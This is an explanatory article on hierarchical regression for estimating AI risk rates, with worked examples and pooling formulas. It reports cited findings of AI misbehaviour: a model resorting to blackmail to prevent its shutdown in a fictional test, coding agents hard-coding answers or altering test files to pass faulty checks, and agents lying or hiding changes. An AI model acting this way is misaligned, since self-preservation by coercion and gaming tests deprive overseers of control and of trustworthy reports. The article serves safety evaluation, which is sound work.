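# Hierarchical regression of AI risk rates on capability, developer, model family and training recipe

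## What problem does this kind of regression solve?

Hierarchical regression of AI risk rates is a statistical method for estimating how often an AI model misbehaves. Regression means predicting one quantity from others. This method predicts the rate of some harmful behaviour, such as cheating on a task, mainly from how capable the model is. It is hierarchical because AI models come in groups. A company usually has several models, and many models share a base model or training method, so results from one model give some information about others in the same group.

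This kind of regression suits an evaluator who has a new model and little time. The evaluator may have 20 or 40 test runs of the new model and several hundred of each older one. Short tests are common because runs cost money. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) put the price of one run at $5 to $50 on the most advanced models, and gave each of 13 models 40 task instances and 35 chains of tasks. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) notes that a single task on some other benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars, and presents statistical software from the UK AI Security Institute written partly for small samples like these.

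### Risk rates

The evaluator wants to know the new model's risk rate, which is the share of test runs, or of uses, in which it shows a defined harmful behaviour. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, ran eight models 45 times each on programming problems with faulty automatic checks. A run counted as reward hacking (going after the score rather than the solution) if the agent hard-coded an answer or altered the test files. That happened in 85 of 360 runs, a risk rate of 23.6%.

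The number of bad runs and the total number of runs both matter. One bad run in 20 and 50 bad runs in 1,000 both give a rate of 5%, but the second estimate is much more precise, and the percentage alone doesn't show that.

A risk rate also depends on the test and the scoring rule. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which measures misaligned behaviour in fine-tuned models, acknowledges that its scoring thresholds are design choices, so a rate at one threshold reflects both the model's behaviour and the choice of cutoff. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, asks that any report of a reward-hacking rate give the unit of analysis, the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the agent could inspect the scoring code. Rates from tests that differ on these points should not go into one regression as if they measured the same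 thing.

A predecessor's rate can be a poor estimate for a new model because rates can change a lot between releases, in either direction. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs of a fictional scenario in which blackmail could prevent its shutdown. Every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on that test, after Anthropic changed its safety training. That result covers only blackmail in that scenario, and later Anthropic case studies describe agents altering records and hiding a code change. In *SABER* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, the harmful outcome rate rose from 72.4% for DeepSeek-V3 to 79.6% for its successor, DeepSeek-V3.2. *SABER* suggests that the newer model got further with its tasks and so had more chances to do damage.

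### Three ways to use the older records

The evaluator could ignore the older models and estimate the new model's rate from its own runs alone, which statisticians call no pooling. At the other extreme, complete pooling combines the runs from all the models and gives every model the same rate.

A teaching note from Stan, a programming language for statistics, shows the trouble with both using baseball records, where later results revealed the true answer. It uses the first 45 attempts at bat by each of 18 players in the 1970 season, and 45 attempts is about the size of an AI agent test. With no pooling, each player's estimate is essentially his own early record. The three best starters had hit in 38% of their attempts and the three worst in 18%. Over the rest of the season, the same two groups hit in 30% and 29%, so nearly all of the early gap was luck.

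Complete pooling errs the other way by giving every player the same estimate, 27%, with a narrow 80% interval from 25% to 29%. But Roberto Clemente hit in 35% of 367 further attempts and Jay Johnstone in 22% of 275. Luck alone would rarely produce a gap that wide over so many attempts, so the players really did differ.

AI tests have the same two problems. A model that cheats in none of 20 runs could still have a true cheating rate of 14%, since a model with that rate would complete 20 runs without cheating about one time in twenty. And a single rate for all models would be badly wrong for many of them. The 13 exploit rates that Thaman reports average 4.6%, but they range from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

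Partial pooling lies between the two. It estimates each model from its own data and the other models' data, weighted by how informative each is. According to Stan's *Hierarchical Logistic Regression*, the data and a prior assumption together determine how much pooling takes place. A new model's estimate moves most of the way to the older models' average if those models all behave alike, and stays close to the new model's own record if they vary a lot. This movement is called shrinkage, and a simple formula gives its size from the number of runs and the variation between models.

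Plain partial pooling pulls each model's estimated rate towards the average of all models, which may be a poor guide to that particular model. A small model from 2024 and a leading model from late 2026, for example, have little in common. Regression instead pulls the estimate towards the rate expected for a model with the same capability, developer, family and training recipe.

### Capability, log-odds and group effects

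The regression's capability term predicts the risk rate from a measure of the model's ability. Some researchers use exam scores. For example, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) averages the results of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Others use success on the kind of task under test, the length of task a model can complete, or just the number of parameters.

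A more capable model may find more ways to cheat, but it also has less need to. The regression therefore has to estimate from the data whether cheating rises or falls with capability.

The effects do not add up on the scale of the rate itself. Five percentage points more than triple a rate of 2% and hardly change a rate of 50%, and taking five points away from 2% gives a negative rate. Regressions of this kind therefore use the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the rate. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, a rate of 1% about −4.6, and a rate of 96% about +3.2. Adding 1 to the log-odds turns 1% into 2.7%, and 50% into 73%. However many effects are added, the result converts back to a rate between 0 and 1. In its simplest form the regression reads:

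log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × capability + developer effect + family effect + recipe effect

Here *a* sets the general level and *b* is the slope on capability. Both are normally fixed effects, meaning coefficients that the regression estimates from the data alone, without pulling them towards a group average. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) followed models through successive stages of training and counted the answers that contained an invented or misattributed citation. The predictor was training stage rather than capability, and its fixed effect was 0.88 in log-odds, so each further stage multiplied the odds of such an answer by about 2.4.

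A random effect is a group's deviation from the average, treated as a draw from a distribution whose spread the regression also estimates. This produces partial pooling. If companies hardly differ once capability is accounted for, the estimated spread is small and every developer effect ends up near zero. Random effects also keep the regression from treating related models as independent evidence. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual question answering, explains that models in one family give correlated results, and that confidence intervals would be too narrow without terms for this correlation.

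Estimating how much groups vary takes a fair number of groups, and researchers do not always have enough. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study of reward hacking in seven models, uses fixed effects for the models on the grounds that seven are too few for a random effect.

The formula has three group terms, and each needs a definition.

The *developer* is the organisation that trains and releases a model. OpenAI, for instance, developed six of the 22 models in Wang and colleagues' original panel. A developer effect is how far one company's models lie above or below the rate expected at their capability. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar exam scores differ in safety from one organisation to another, which suggests that the regression needs this term.

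A *model family* is a set of models that share a base model or a pretraining run, the long first phase of training on large amounts of text. In Naboulsi's data, for example, Meta's base model Llama 3.1 8B and the three Tülu 3 models that the Allen Institute for AI trained from it belong to one family, although they come from two developers. Published papers use the term more loosely. Gomez's five "model families" are five companies, so anyone who combines results from several papers has to check what the label means in each.

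The *training recipe* covers the methods applied after pretraining, such as supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, or reinforcement learning, in which it gets rewards for results. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and a pretraining run, but V3 was then trained mainly with supervised fine-tuning, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. Thaman measured exploit rates of 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. The 0.6% does not correspond to a whole number of runs at the sample sizes in the paper, so a regression would need the raw counts, but a gap this large is still a good reason to give the recipe its own term. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, also found markedly different safety results among agents of comparable competence. It attributes the differences largely to post-training, though it did not vary the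 training itself.

### Where the method comes from

These statistical methods are not new. The baseball records come from a 1975 paper by Bradley Efron and Carl Morris, and hierarchical models of counts have long been standard in other fields. Luettgau and colleagues brought the approach to AI evaluation and mention developers as one possible source of variation. But their worked examples are about capability scores, and the two that compare benchmarks pool across subject areas, not companies.

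No published study appears to model a rate of misbehaviour using capability, developer, family and recipe together. Searches of the preprint server arXiv up to November 2026 found none, although they could have missed work published only elsewhere. Several papers each contain some of the parts. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) has the most complete treatment of model groups, but its outcome is whether a model solves school mathematics problems, and its family term combines the effects of pretraining data and training recipe. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) uses capability tier to predict a behaviour, advice that loses sight of the user's goal. It leaves out a random effect for the individual model because, with three to seven models per tier, model and tier effects would be hard to tell apart.

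| Study | Outcome | Capability | Developer | Family | Training recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naboulsi | Fabricated citations | none | none | random effect | fixed effect (stage) |
| Gomez | Reward hacking | none | none | none (random effect for each model) | none |
| *When Empathy Misses the Goal* | Advice that misses the user's goal | fixed effect (tier) | none | none | none |
| Enevoldsen and colleagues | Mathematics accuracy | fixed effect (model size) | none | random effect | none (fixed effect for reasoning mode) |
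| *INCLUDE-2.0* | Question-answering accuracy | fixed effect (parameter count) | none | random effect | none |

Naboulsi's regression comes closest to this kind of regression. It uses 42,845 answers from twelve models in three families, with training stage as a fixed effect and random effects for family, model and question. It has no capability or developer term. A developer term would not have helped much, because its effect would have overlapped heavily with that of training stage. Meta made the two Llama base models, and the Allen Institute made the other ten, including every model with any post-training.

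## How does partial pooling work, step by step?

A formula that adds up capability and group effects gives a rate, but an evaluator has counts, such as 12 bad runs out of 100. It also gives the same rate to any two models that match in capability, developer, family and recipe, though the rates of real models that match in these ways can still differ. The full regression therefore needs a line that relates the rate to the counts and a term for the individual model.

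### The full equation

For each AI model the regression reads:

y ~ Binomial(n, p)

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × x + d + f + r + m

d ~ Normal(0, σd), f ~ Normal(0, σf), r ~ Normal(0, σr), m ~ Normal(0, σm)

The sign ~ means "follows this distribution". The symbols are:

- *y* is the number of runs in which the model misbehaved, *n* is the number of runs, and *p* is the model's true risk rate, which nobody observes directly.
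- *x* is the model's capability score, usually rescaled so that 0 is an average model.
- *a* is then the log-odds for a model of average capability with no group effects, and *b* is the change in log-odds for each extra unit of capability.
- *d*, *f* and *r* are the effects of the model's developer, family and training recipe. All models from one developer share the same *d*.
- *m* is the model's own deviation, after everything else.
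- σd, σf, σr and σm are the spreads, the standard deviations of the four kinds of effect.

The binomial line describes the chance variation in test results. It treats runs as independent, each with the same probability *p* of misbehaviour, like tosses of a biased coin. A model with a true rate of 10% will average 10 bad runs in 100, but any count from 4 to 16 would be unremarkable.

How an analyst codes *d*, *f* and *r* depends on whether each model family belongs to one developer or spans several. A risk regression on individual runs would normally also need a term for each test item, because runs of the same item tend to have similar results. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of how often five language models yield to a user's pressure on medical questions, includes a random effect for each question as well as one for each model.

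The term *m* is easy to leave out, but without it, 1,000 runs of a company's only tested model would wrongly count as 1,000 independent pieces of evidence about the company.

### How the spreads come out of the data

The effects and the spreads depend on each other. For example, a small σd forces every developer effect close to zero. Statistical software therefore estimates all of them together.

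The estimates of σm and σd come from variation in the observed log-odds. If 20 ungrouped models have 100 runs each, their observed log-odds differ partly because the models differ and partly by chance, and the two variances add. If the observed variance is 0.35 and the counts imply a sampling variance of about 0.10, the remaining 0.25 is the estimated variance between models, and its square root gives a σm of 0.5. With several models per developer, σd is estimated from how much more alike models from the same developer are than models from different developers.

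Raw standard deviations can mislead here. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) measured the share of emails in which AI agents running simulated businesses lied, manipulated or proposed collusion. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%. The standard deviation across versions within a family (roughly, one company's models) averaged 10.04 percentage points, compared with 2.17 points between families. The paper concludes that family is not the main source of variation.

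Some of those 10 points are due to chance. The smallest total for a model is 21 emails, and at that size a true rate of 15% has a standard error of about 8 points. The 2.17 points also reflect differences between versions, as well as any between families. If each family had five versions, the version differences alone would make the family averages vary by about 4.5 points. A hierarchical regression first removes the variation due to chance, then divides the rest between families and versions. With these figures, it might well estimate a family spread near zero.

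Most of the software for this is Bayesian. The analyst first gives each spread a prior, a distribution of values that seem plausible before seeing the data. A common choice is the half-normal, the upper half of a bell curve centred on zero, which gives small spreads more weight but allows larger ones. The program then draws thousands of complete sets of values for *a*, *b*, the effects and the spreads, and draws sets more often when they fit both the priors and the observed counts well. The average of the draws gives the estimates, and their scatter gives the uncertainty.

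Stan's baseball note does this for its 18 players, with a single spread on the log-odds scale. The estimated spread is 0.17, with an 80% interval from 0.03 to 0.32, so the players may have differed very little. Their early hit rates ran from 16% to 40%, but the partially pooled estimates run only from 24% to 29%. The note scores each method by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the results from the rest of the season, where a number closer to zero is better. Partial pooling on the log-odds scale scored −71.6, complete pooling −74.7 and no pooling −97.2.

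Spreads near zero are also hard to sample, because all the effects that depend on them must be near zero too, which leaves the program only a narrow region to explore. The usual remedy is to draw a standardised score for each effect and multiply it by the spread, instead of drawing the effect directly. In the baseball data, this change and smaller steps together raised the number of effectively independent draws for the spread from 236 to 3,634 out of 10,000.

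Programs that compute the single best-fitting spread, without a prior, can return exactly zero. *A beta-binomial model respecting randomization* (2026), a paper on combining medical trials, notes that random-effects analyses of rare events often revert to a fixed-effect model for this reason. A developer spread of zero would mean that all developers are identical, when the data may only be too sparse to show a difference. With few developers, the spread is uncertain whichever method the analyst uses.

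### The shrinkage weight

Once the spreads are known, we can calculate the amount of shrinkage. Let *c* be the log-odds the regression predicts for a model without using that model's own runs. The model's true log-odds are *c* + *u*, where *u* is the sum of its group and model effects and has variance τ². Its observed log-odds are *c* + *u* + *e*, where *e* is luck and has variance *v*. For a binomial count of *y* out of *n*, *v* is roughly 1/*y* + 1/(*n* − *y*).

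A pooled estimate is a weighted average of the observed log-odds and the expected log-odds, with weight *w* on the observed value:

estimate = w × (c + u + e) + (1 − w) × c

Subtracting the true value *c* + *u* leaves the error, which is w × e − (1 − w) × u. Since *e* and *u* are independent, the average squared error is

w² × v + (1 − w)² × τ²

A larger *w* lets in more luck, and a smaller *w* ignores more of the model's real deviation. Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives 2wv = 2(1 − w)τ², and so

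**w = τ² / (τ² + v)**

The weight on the model's own record is the between-group variance divided by the sum of the between-group and sampling variances. Fairall and Glinnan (2026), in *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, derive the same weight for pooling economic studies and show that it is the only minimum when the centre is known and the effects are normal.

In practice the regression also has to estimate the centre. Fairall and Glinnan show that, when there is little prior information about the centre, each group contributes to that estimate in proportion to its *w*. So a model with few runs has its estimate moved further towards the centre and also has less effect on where the centre is.

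The centre also changes as evidence about the groups builds up. If a developer already has ten well-tested models, the regression can estimate that developer's effect fairly well, and the effect belongs in *c*. Then τ² covers only the remaining uncertainty about the new model, so the new model's own runs get less weight.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the regression predicts log-odds of −3.0 for a new model, which is a rate of 4.7%. The developer spread is 0.6 and the model spread is 0.5, and there are no family or recipe effects. Nobody has tested the developer's other models. The between-group variance is then 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.61.

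One evaluator sees 12 bad runs in 100. Another, with less money, sees 3 in 25. Both observed rates are 12%, but the estimates differ:

| | 12 of 100 | 3 of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed log-odds | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| Sampling variance *v* | 1/12 + 1/88 = 0.095 | 1/3 + 1/22 = 0.379 |
| Weight *w* | 0.61 / 0.705 = 0.87 | 0.61 / 0.989 = 0.62 |
| Pooled log-odds | −2.13 | −2.38 |
| Pooled rate | 10.6% | 8.5% |

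With 100 runs the estimate stays close to the observed 12%, but with 25 runs it moves more than a third of the way back to −3.0. The 95% interval is also wider for the smaller test, at roughly 3% to 19% compared with 6% to 17% for the larger one. The formula for *v* is an approximation, but it works well enough here. A direct binomial calculation gives average rates of 10.6% for 100 runs and 8.6% for 25.

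The regression also divides the excess between the developer and the model. In the larger test, the pooled log-odds are 0.87 above expectation. Data from one model cannot show which of the two is responsible, so the regression splits the 0.87 in proportion to their variances, 0.36 for developers and 0.25 for models. About 0.51 goes to the developer and 0.36 to the model. Before any testing, the estimate for the developer's next release at the same capability would then start at log-odds of about −2.49, or 7.7% instead of 4.7%.

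If the developer effect were already known to be +0.6 from the developer's earlier models, the centre would be −2.4, or 8.3%, and only the model variance of 0.25 would remain. The evaluator with 3 bad runs in 25 would then estimate a rate of 9.6% instead of 8.5%.

### Zero counts

Many safety tests end with no bad runs, but the true rate could still be sizeable. With 0 bad runs out of 40, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 7% without pooling.

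The shortcut formula fails here because the observed log-odds are the logarithm of 0/40, which is minus infinity, and the sampling variance, 1/0 + 1/40, is infinite. The usual normal approximation for a percentage is more misleading. Its standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is zero when the observed rate is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% and 40 clean runs appear to prove that the model never misbehaves. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against intervals based on the central limit theorem, such as this one, for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. It found that bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results, also do badly on small tests, and that Bayesian intervals and better-suited classical ones are much more reliable.

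A common workaround is to add a small constant to both counts. Adding 0.5 in the invented example turns 0 of 40 into 0.5 bad runs and 40.5 clean ones, and gives a pooled estimate of 3.5%. Adding 0.1 gives 4.0%. Smaller constants keep the estimate closer to the original 4.7%, so the 40 clean runs have less influence on it. *Empirical prior distributions for Bayesian meta-analyses* (2023) warns that such corrections can bias results, especially when the groups in a comparison differ in size.

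The binomial line in the regression needs no correction when all 40 runs are clean. If the rate is p, the probability of 40 clean runs is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which is 67% at a rate of 1%, 14% at 4.7% and 1.5% at 10%. Combining these probabilities with the invented spreads gives an average rate of about 2.9% and a 95% interval from 0.7% to about 7%.

Medical statisticians have the same problem with rare side effects. In *Meta-analysis of few studies involving rare events*, Günhan, Röver and Friede (2018) combined a binomial likelihood with normal random effects and a mild prior on the treatment effect. In their simulations of a few small trials, this model had less bias, shorter intervals and similar coverage compared with either the same model without the prior or a maximum-likelihood fit. These results support using a binomial likelihood here, but they are little evidence of how well an AI risk regression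 would do, because the simulations were of treatment effects in trials.

A regression with a separate fixed effect for each model can drop models that had no harmful outcomes, because the best-fitting effect for such a model is minus infinity. Statisticians call this separation. It happened in *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test of AI agents that use tools. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had no harmful outcomes, so they dropped out of the regression, leaving 27 models. This mattered little there because the aim was to compare prompts within each model. It would be a serious problem for estimating risk rates, because an estimate based only on the remaining models would be too high for the field as a whole.

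Pooling can also keep a model with no successes in the regression, but it cannot show how a condition affects that model's odds of success. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), ten of 13 model checkpoints never produced a team success. The study put priors on its effects and spreads, but the results from those ten checkpoints still could not show whether the experimental condition changed their odds.

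An analysis can also use a prior without pooling. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often GPT-4o mini would refuse each of 100 harmful requests, treating each request separately. The model refused 98 of them when it always gave its most likely wording. Based on 50 varied answers per request, the most likely number of requests with a refusal rate above 95% was 94.

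That approach handles zeros, but the estimate depends on a prior the analyst picks by hand. For 0 of 40, the prior they used for refusals would give an average rate of 1.2%, while the flat prior from their other case study would give 2.4%. In a hierarchical regression, most of the prior comes from the other models' records.

### When pooling makes an estimate worse

Pooling lowers the error on average across models, but it can raise it for a particular one. Fairall and Glinnan give the exact condition for a fixed centre. Write θ for the model's true log-odds. The pooled estimate has a smaller expected squared error than the model's own record only if

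(c − θ)² < v × (1 + w) / (1 − w)

The left side is the squared distance between the model and the centre. The right side grows with the sampling variance. So pooling makes a model's estimate less accurate when the model is far from the centre or when its own estimate is already precise.

With the weight derived above, the right side simplifies to 2τ² + v. In the invented example with 100 runs, pooling therefore helps as long as the model's true log-odds are within about 1.15 of the expected −3.0. The upper limit of that range is a true rate of about 13.5%. If the spreads are right, roughly one model in fourteen has a true rate above this limit, and its pooled estimate will tend to be too low.

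This loss of accuracy is a problem for safety work because the models with unusually high rates are the ones an evaluator most needs to find. A model with 30 bad runs in 100 would get a pooled estimate of 27%, which is tolerable, but a model with 6 in 20, the same raw rate, would get 19%. Publishing only the 19% would hide a warning sign, so evaluators should report the raw counts next to it.

Roberto Clemente is an example of this in the baseball data. He hit 40% early in the season, and partial pooling lowered his estimate to 29%. He hit 35% over the rest of the season, so the pooled estimate was about as far off as his early record. He really was an unusually good hitter, but partial pooling treated most of his early lead over other players as luck.

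Partial pooling usually does not distort a precise record, because *w* is then close to 1. In the example, 120 bad runs in 1,000 give an estimate of 11.8%, barely below the observed 12%. Pooling can distort the estimate when the weight does not match the data. An analyst who always gave the model's own record half the weight would estimate 7.6% from the same 1,000 runs.

A spread that is too small does the same kind of harm, but the harm is harder to notice because *w* is too small for every model at once. Fairall and Glinnan recommend reporting the estimates over a range of pooling strengths. For a risk regression, that would mean giving each model's rate under several plausible values of the spreads, so that readers can see if a release looks acceptable only when, for example, the developer spread is 0.2.

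### HiBayES

HiBayES, from the UK AI Security Institute, is the closest to ready-made software for this kind of regression. It reads logs from Inspect, the institute's testing framework, and fits hierarchical Bayesian regressions to the counts. By default, it runs four separate chains of random draws, and the analyst checks that the chains agree before trusting the result. It can also compare regressions with WAIC, a score that estimates how well each would predict new data.

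Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate it with three analyses of capability. One uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The model scored 47% on coding, with a 95% interval from 44% to 49%, and 84% on reasoning, with an interval from 83% to 85%. A plain average of all the answers would be about 78%, because there were about five times as many reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated overall performance as midway between the two scores, with an interval that covers both.

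Another analysis compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, with benchmarks grouped into domains and domains into models. GPT-4o did better on DS-1000, a data-science coding test, and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Ordinary t-tests showed the same differences, because each benchmark had hundreds or thousands of answers and pooling therefore changed the estimates little.

The third is closer to an agent safety test. It covers four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten repeats per task and model. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. A binomial regression fits this pattern badly, so Luettgau and colleagues also fitted a beta-binomial one, in which each task has its own success rate drawn from a shared distribution. It had the better WAIC score, and they recommend it for agent tests in general.

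The same applies to risk rates. Suppose the invented 12 bad runs in 100 came from 25 tasks with four repeats each, and the model cheated every time on three tasks and never on the others. The repeats would then add almost no information, so the record should count as 3 in 25 rather than 12 in 100. The right estimate would be about 8.5%, not 10.6%. A plain binomial regression would treat all 100 runs as independent and give the record too much weight.

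The paper claims that HiBayES gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Partial pooling makes that possible when there are similar evaluations to borrow from. But the GAIA analysis, the paper's example of scarce data, has 11,650 observations in total, and none of the three analyses includes a check of its estimates against a known true rate or later results. The baseball study is better evidence for pooling small samples because it includes a comparison with later results.

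The paper gives several of its spreads a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1, a choice that needs care in a small risk study. This prior puts about 95% of the probability below 0.2. Thousands of answers overrode it in the analysis of coding and reasoning, but a few dozen runs might not. If the total spread in the invented example were 0.1, the model with 12 bad runs in 100 would get an estimate of 5.2%, less than half its observed rate.

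The other is a rule that two models count as equivalent when the narrower of their two intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. If the invented results of 12 in 100 and 3 in 25 came from two different models, those models would count as equivalent, since 6% to 17% fits inside 3% to 19%. But the model with 25 runs could have a true rate of 4% or 18%. A wide interval shows that the model had few runs, and the rule is most likely to mislead when there is the least data.

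HiBayES can fit the equation at the start of this section because it accepts user-written regressions. Luettgau and colleagues list predicting an untested model's capabilities from those of another model by the same developer or in the same family as future work.

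## How are developer, lineage and training recipe written into the model?

The developer, family and recipe terms depend on how the analyst labels each AI model, because models with the same label share an effect.

### Nested and crossed effects

Effects are nested when every smaller group belongs to only one larger group. If each family came from a single developer, models would be nested in families and families in developers, like pupils in classes and classes in schools. Effects are crossed when the groups overlap. Reinforcement learning is crossed with developer, because many developers use it and most of them also release models trained in other ways.

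| Model | Developer | Family | Training after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | mainly supervised fine-tuning |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek | Qwen3 | fine-tuning on another model's answers |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | Qwen3 | fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | Allen Institute | OLMo 2 | fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning |
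| Tülu 3 8B | Allen Institute | Llama 3.1 | fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning |

Families would be nested in developers here except for two models. DeepSeek built one of its models on Alibaba's Qwen3, and the Allen Institute built Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1. The recipe is crossed with family because the Allen Institute used much the same later training on two different base models.

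The labels determine how much evidence about one model changes the estimate for another. The covariance between two models' log-odds is the sum of the variances of the effects they share. With invented standard deviations of 0.6 for developers, 0.4 for families, 0.3 for recipes and 0.5 for individual models, each model has a total variance of 0.86. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share a developer and a family, so their covariance is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 and their correlation is 0.60. The two Qwen3 models share only a family, so their correlation is 0.19. R1-Zero and Tülu 3 share no label, so a bad result for one does not change the estimate for the other.

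Labels also have to be unique. If an analyst calls the models in every family "small" and "large", most programs will treat all the small models as one group.

### Coding the training recipe

A study may have only two or three recipes, too few to estimate the spread of recipe effects reliably. Even if the analyst knew three recipe effects exactly, a 95% interval for their spread would run from about half the estimate to six times it. With two recipes, the upper end would be 32 times the estimate. The amount of shrinkage would then depend largely on the prior.

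With so few recipes, a fixed effect is usually better than a random effect, because the model doesn't have to estimate how much recipes vary. But fixed effects aren't shrunk towards a common mean, so a recipe with only two tested models can get an extreme coefficient. A mild prior centred on zero reduces this risk. A fixed effect also gives no prediction for a recipe missing from the data, whereas a random effect gives a range. A random effect starts to make sense with eight or ten recipes.

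Most recent models have had several kinds of training. A yes-or-no variable for each method works better than a label for each combination, because many combinations would contain only one model. In the table, Tülu 3 would get a yes for fine-tuning, preference tuning (training on which of two answers is preferred) and reinforcement learning, while R1-Zero would get a yes only for reinforcement learning. Both models would then contribute to the estimated effect of reinforcement learning. This coding assumes that the effects of the methods add up and that the order of training does not matter, which may be wrong.

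Many companies do not disclose their recipes. A single "undisclosed" category would mostly contain closed models from a few large companies, so its coefficient would pick up anything else those companies have in common. Leaving these models out would be worse, since they are often the ones an evaluator cares about. If recipe is a random effect, the analyst can give each undisclosed recipe its own level. The regression then cannot separate the recipe effect from the model's own effect, and the prediction interval is appropriately wider. If there is outside evidence about the recipe, a Bayesian program can average over the possibilities, for example with 70% probability on one recipe and 30% on another.

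A distilled model starts from a base model and learns from the answers of another model, its teacher. *LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2025) compared the answers of 305 models and found that Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek's were close to the Qwen3 cluster. This supports labelling a distilled model's family by its base. But the comparison used ordinary questions, and a student could still pick up its teacher's habit of cheating. It is reasonable to code the base as the family and distillation as part of the recipe, and to add a teacher effect if the data include several students of the same teacher.

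### The closest published template

Enevoldsen and colleagues show how several levels fit together, although their outcome is whether a model solves a school mathematics problem. They tested 35 open-weight models in 15 languages. Eleven of the models ran both with and without reasoning (working through a problem at length before answering), which makes 46 variants. The regression has fixed effects for model size, reasoning and features of the language, and three random effects for the models:

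| Random effect | Groups | Estimated spread in log-odds | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 9 | 1.31 | Related models share pretraining data and post-training, and should not count as independent evidence |
| Model | 35 | 0.73 | Each model has strengths of its own |
| Reasoning variant | 46 | 0.13 | The benefit of reasoning may differ from model to model |

Model families differ widely even after the regression accounts for size. A family one standard deviation above average would score 79% where an average family scores 50%.

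Reasoning has only two levels, on and off, so it is a fixed effect. Its estimated coefficient is 0.67, which means reasoning roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer for a model of average size. The variant term stops the regression from treating thousands of answers from 11 models as thousands of separate tests of whether reasoning helps.

Two of the coding choices would need to change for a risk regression. There is no developer term, so Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 count as three unrelated families. The reasoning effect also covers both Qwen3, where reasoning is a switch on a single model, and the Allen Institute's OLMo 3, which has separately trained Think and Instruct models. A risk regression should separate a setting chosen at test time from a difference in training.

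Enevoldsen and colleagues also tested the regression by leaving out one language at a time, refitting it to the others and predicting each model's score in the missing language. The average error was 5.98 percentage points, 39% lower than when they used the model's average score in the other languages as the prediction. They then added some results from the missing language, using question templates with 20 versions each that varied the names and numbers. Adding 10 templates cut the error to 4.19 points, and adding 20 templates cut it to 2.73.

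With one template, the error rose to 8.38 points, and with two it rose to 7.02. This is probably because a template can be unusually hard in one language. The main regression has no term for this, so it can treat 20 versions of one template as 20 separate pieces of evidence about the language.

Predicting rates for a new release is harder than for a new language, because in the language test the regression already had estimates for every family, model and variant. For a new model from a known family, the model and variant effects are unknown, and their combined standard deviation is 0.74 in log-odds. If the predicted rate is 50%, one standard deviation either way covers 32% to 68%. For a model from a new family, the standard deviation is 1.50 and the range is 18% to 82%.

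### Slopes that vary by family

The basic equation gives every family the same slope on capability. A random slope relaxes this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + f + (b + g) × x + other effects

Here *b* is the average slope and *g* is the family's deviation from it, drawn from a distribution with its own spread. *INCLUDE-2.0* uses random slopes because accuracy may rise faster with model size in some families than in others. Its estimated slopes on the logarithm of parameter count range from 0.08 for Apertus, a Swiss family, to 0.57 for Google's Gemma, with an average of 0.33 over six families. The analysis includes six Gemma models but only two Apertus models, so the Apertus slope depends on one comparison. The study left out the four Tiny Aya models because they are all the same size, so it could not estimate a slope for them.

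Both studies try to explain capability, whereas a risk regression uses it as a predictor. The family effect is therefore the difference in risk between families that remains after accounting for capability, so we can't infer its size from the spread of 1.31 in the mathematics study. The slope on capability can also be positive in one family and negative in another. Suppose the average slope is −0.2, but one family has a slope of +0.5 because its training rewards passing tests by any means. If a model in that family has a 5% risk rate, the average slope predicts a rate of 3.4% for a successor two units more capable, while the family's own slope predicts 12.5%.

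Random slopes therefore matter more for risk rates, but there is much less data to estimate them. The mathematics regression used 1.38 million answers, while a risk dataset of 30 models with 40 runs each has only 1,200 runs, and most of those probably don't show the risky behavior. If a family has only two or three tested models, its estimated slope will be close to the average whatever its true slope is. An analyst with this little data should fit the regression with and without random slopes and report whether the prediction for the new release changes.

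### When models descend from one another

With a family label, two models share either the whole family effect or none of it. Enevoldsen and colleagues split Qwen into three families, while *INCLUDE-2.0* counts all its Qwen models as one family. The split ignores anything the generations have in common, and the single label treats models from different generations as if they were as closely related as models from the same generation.

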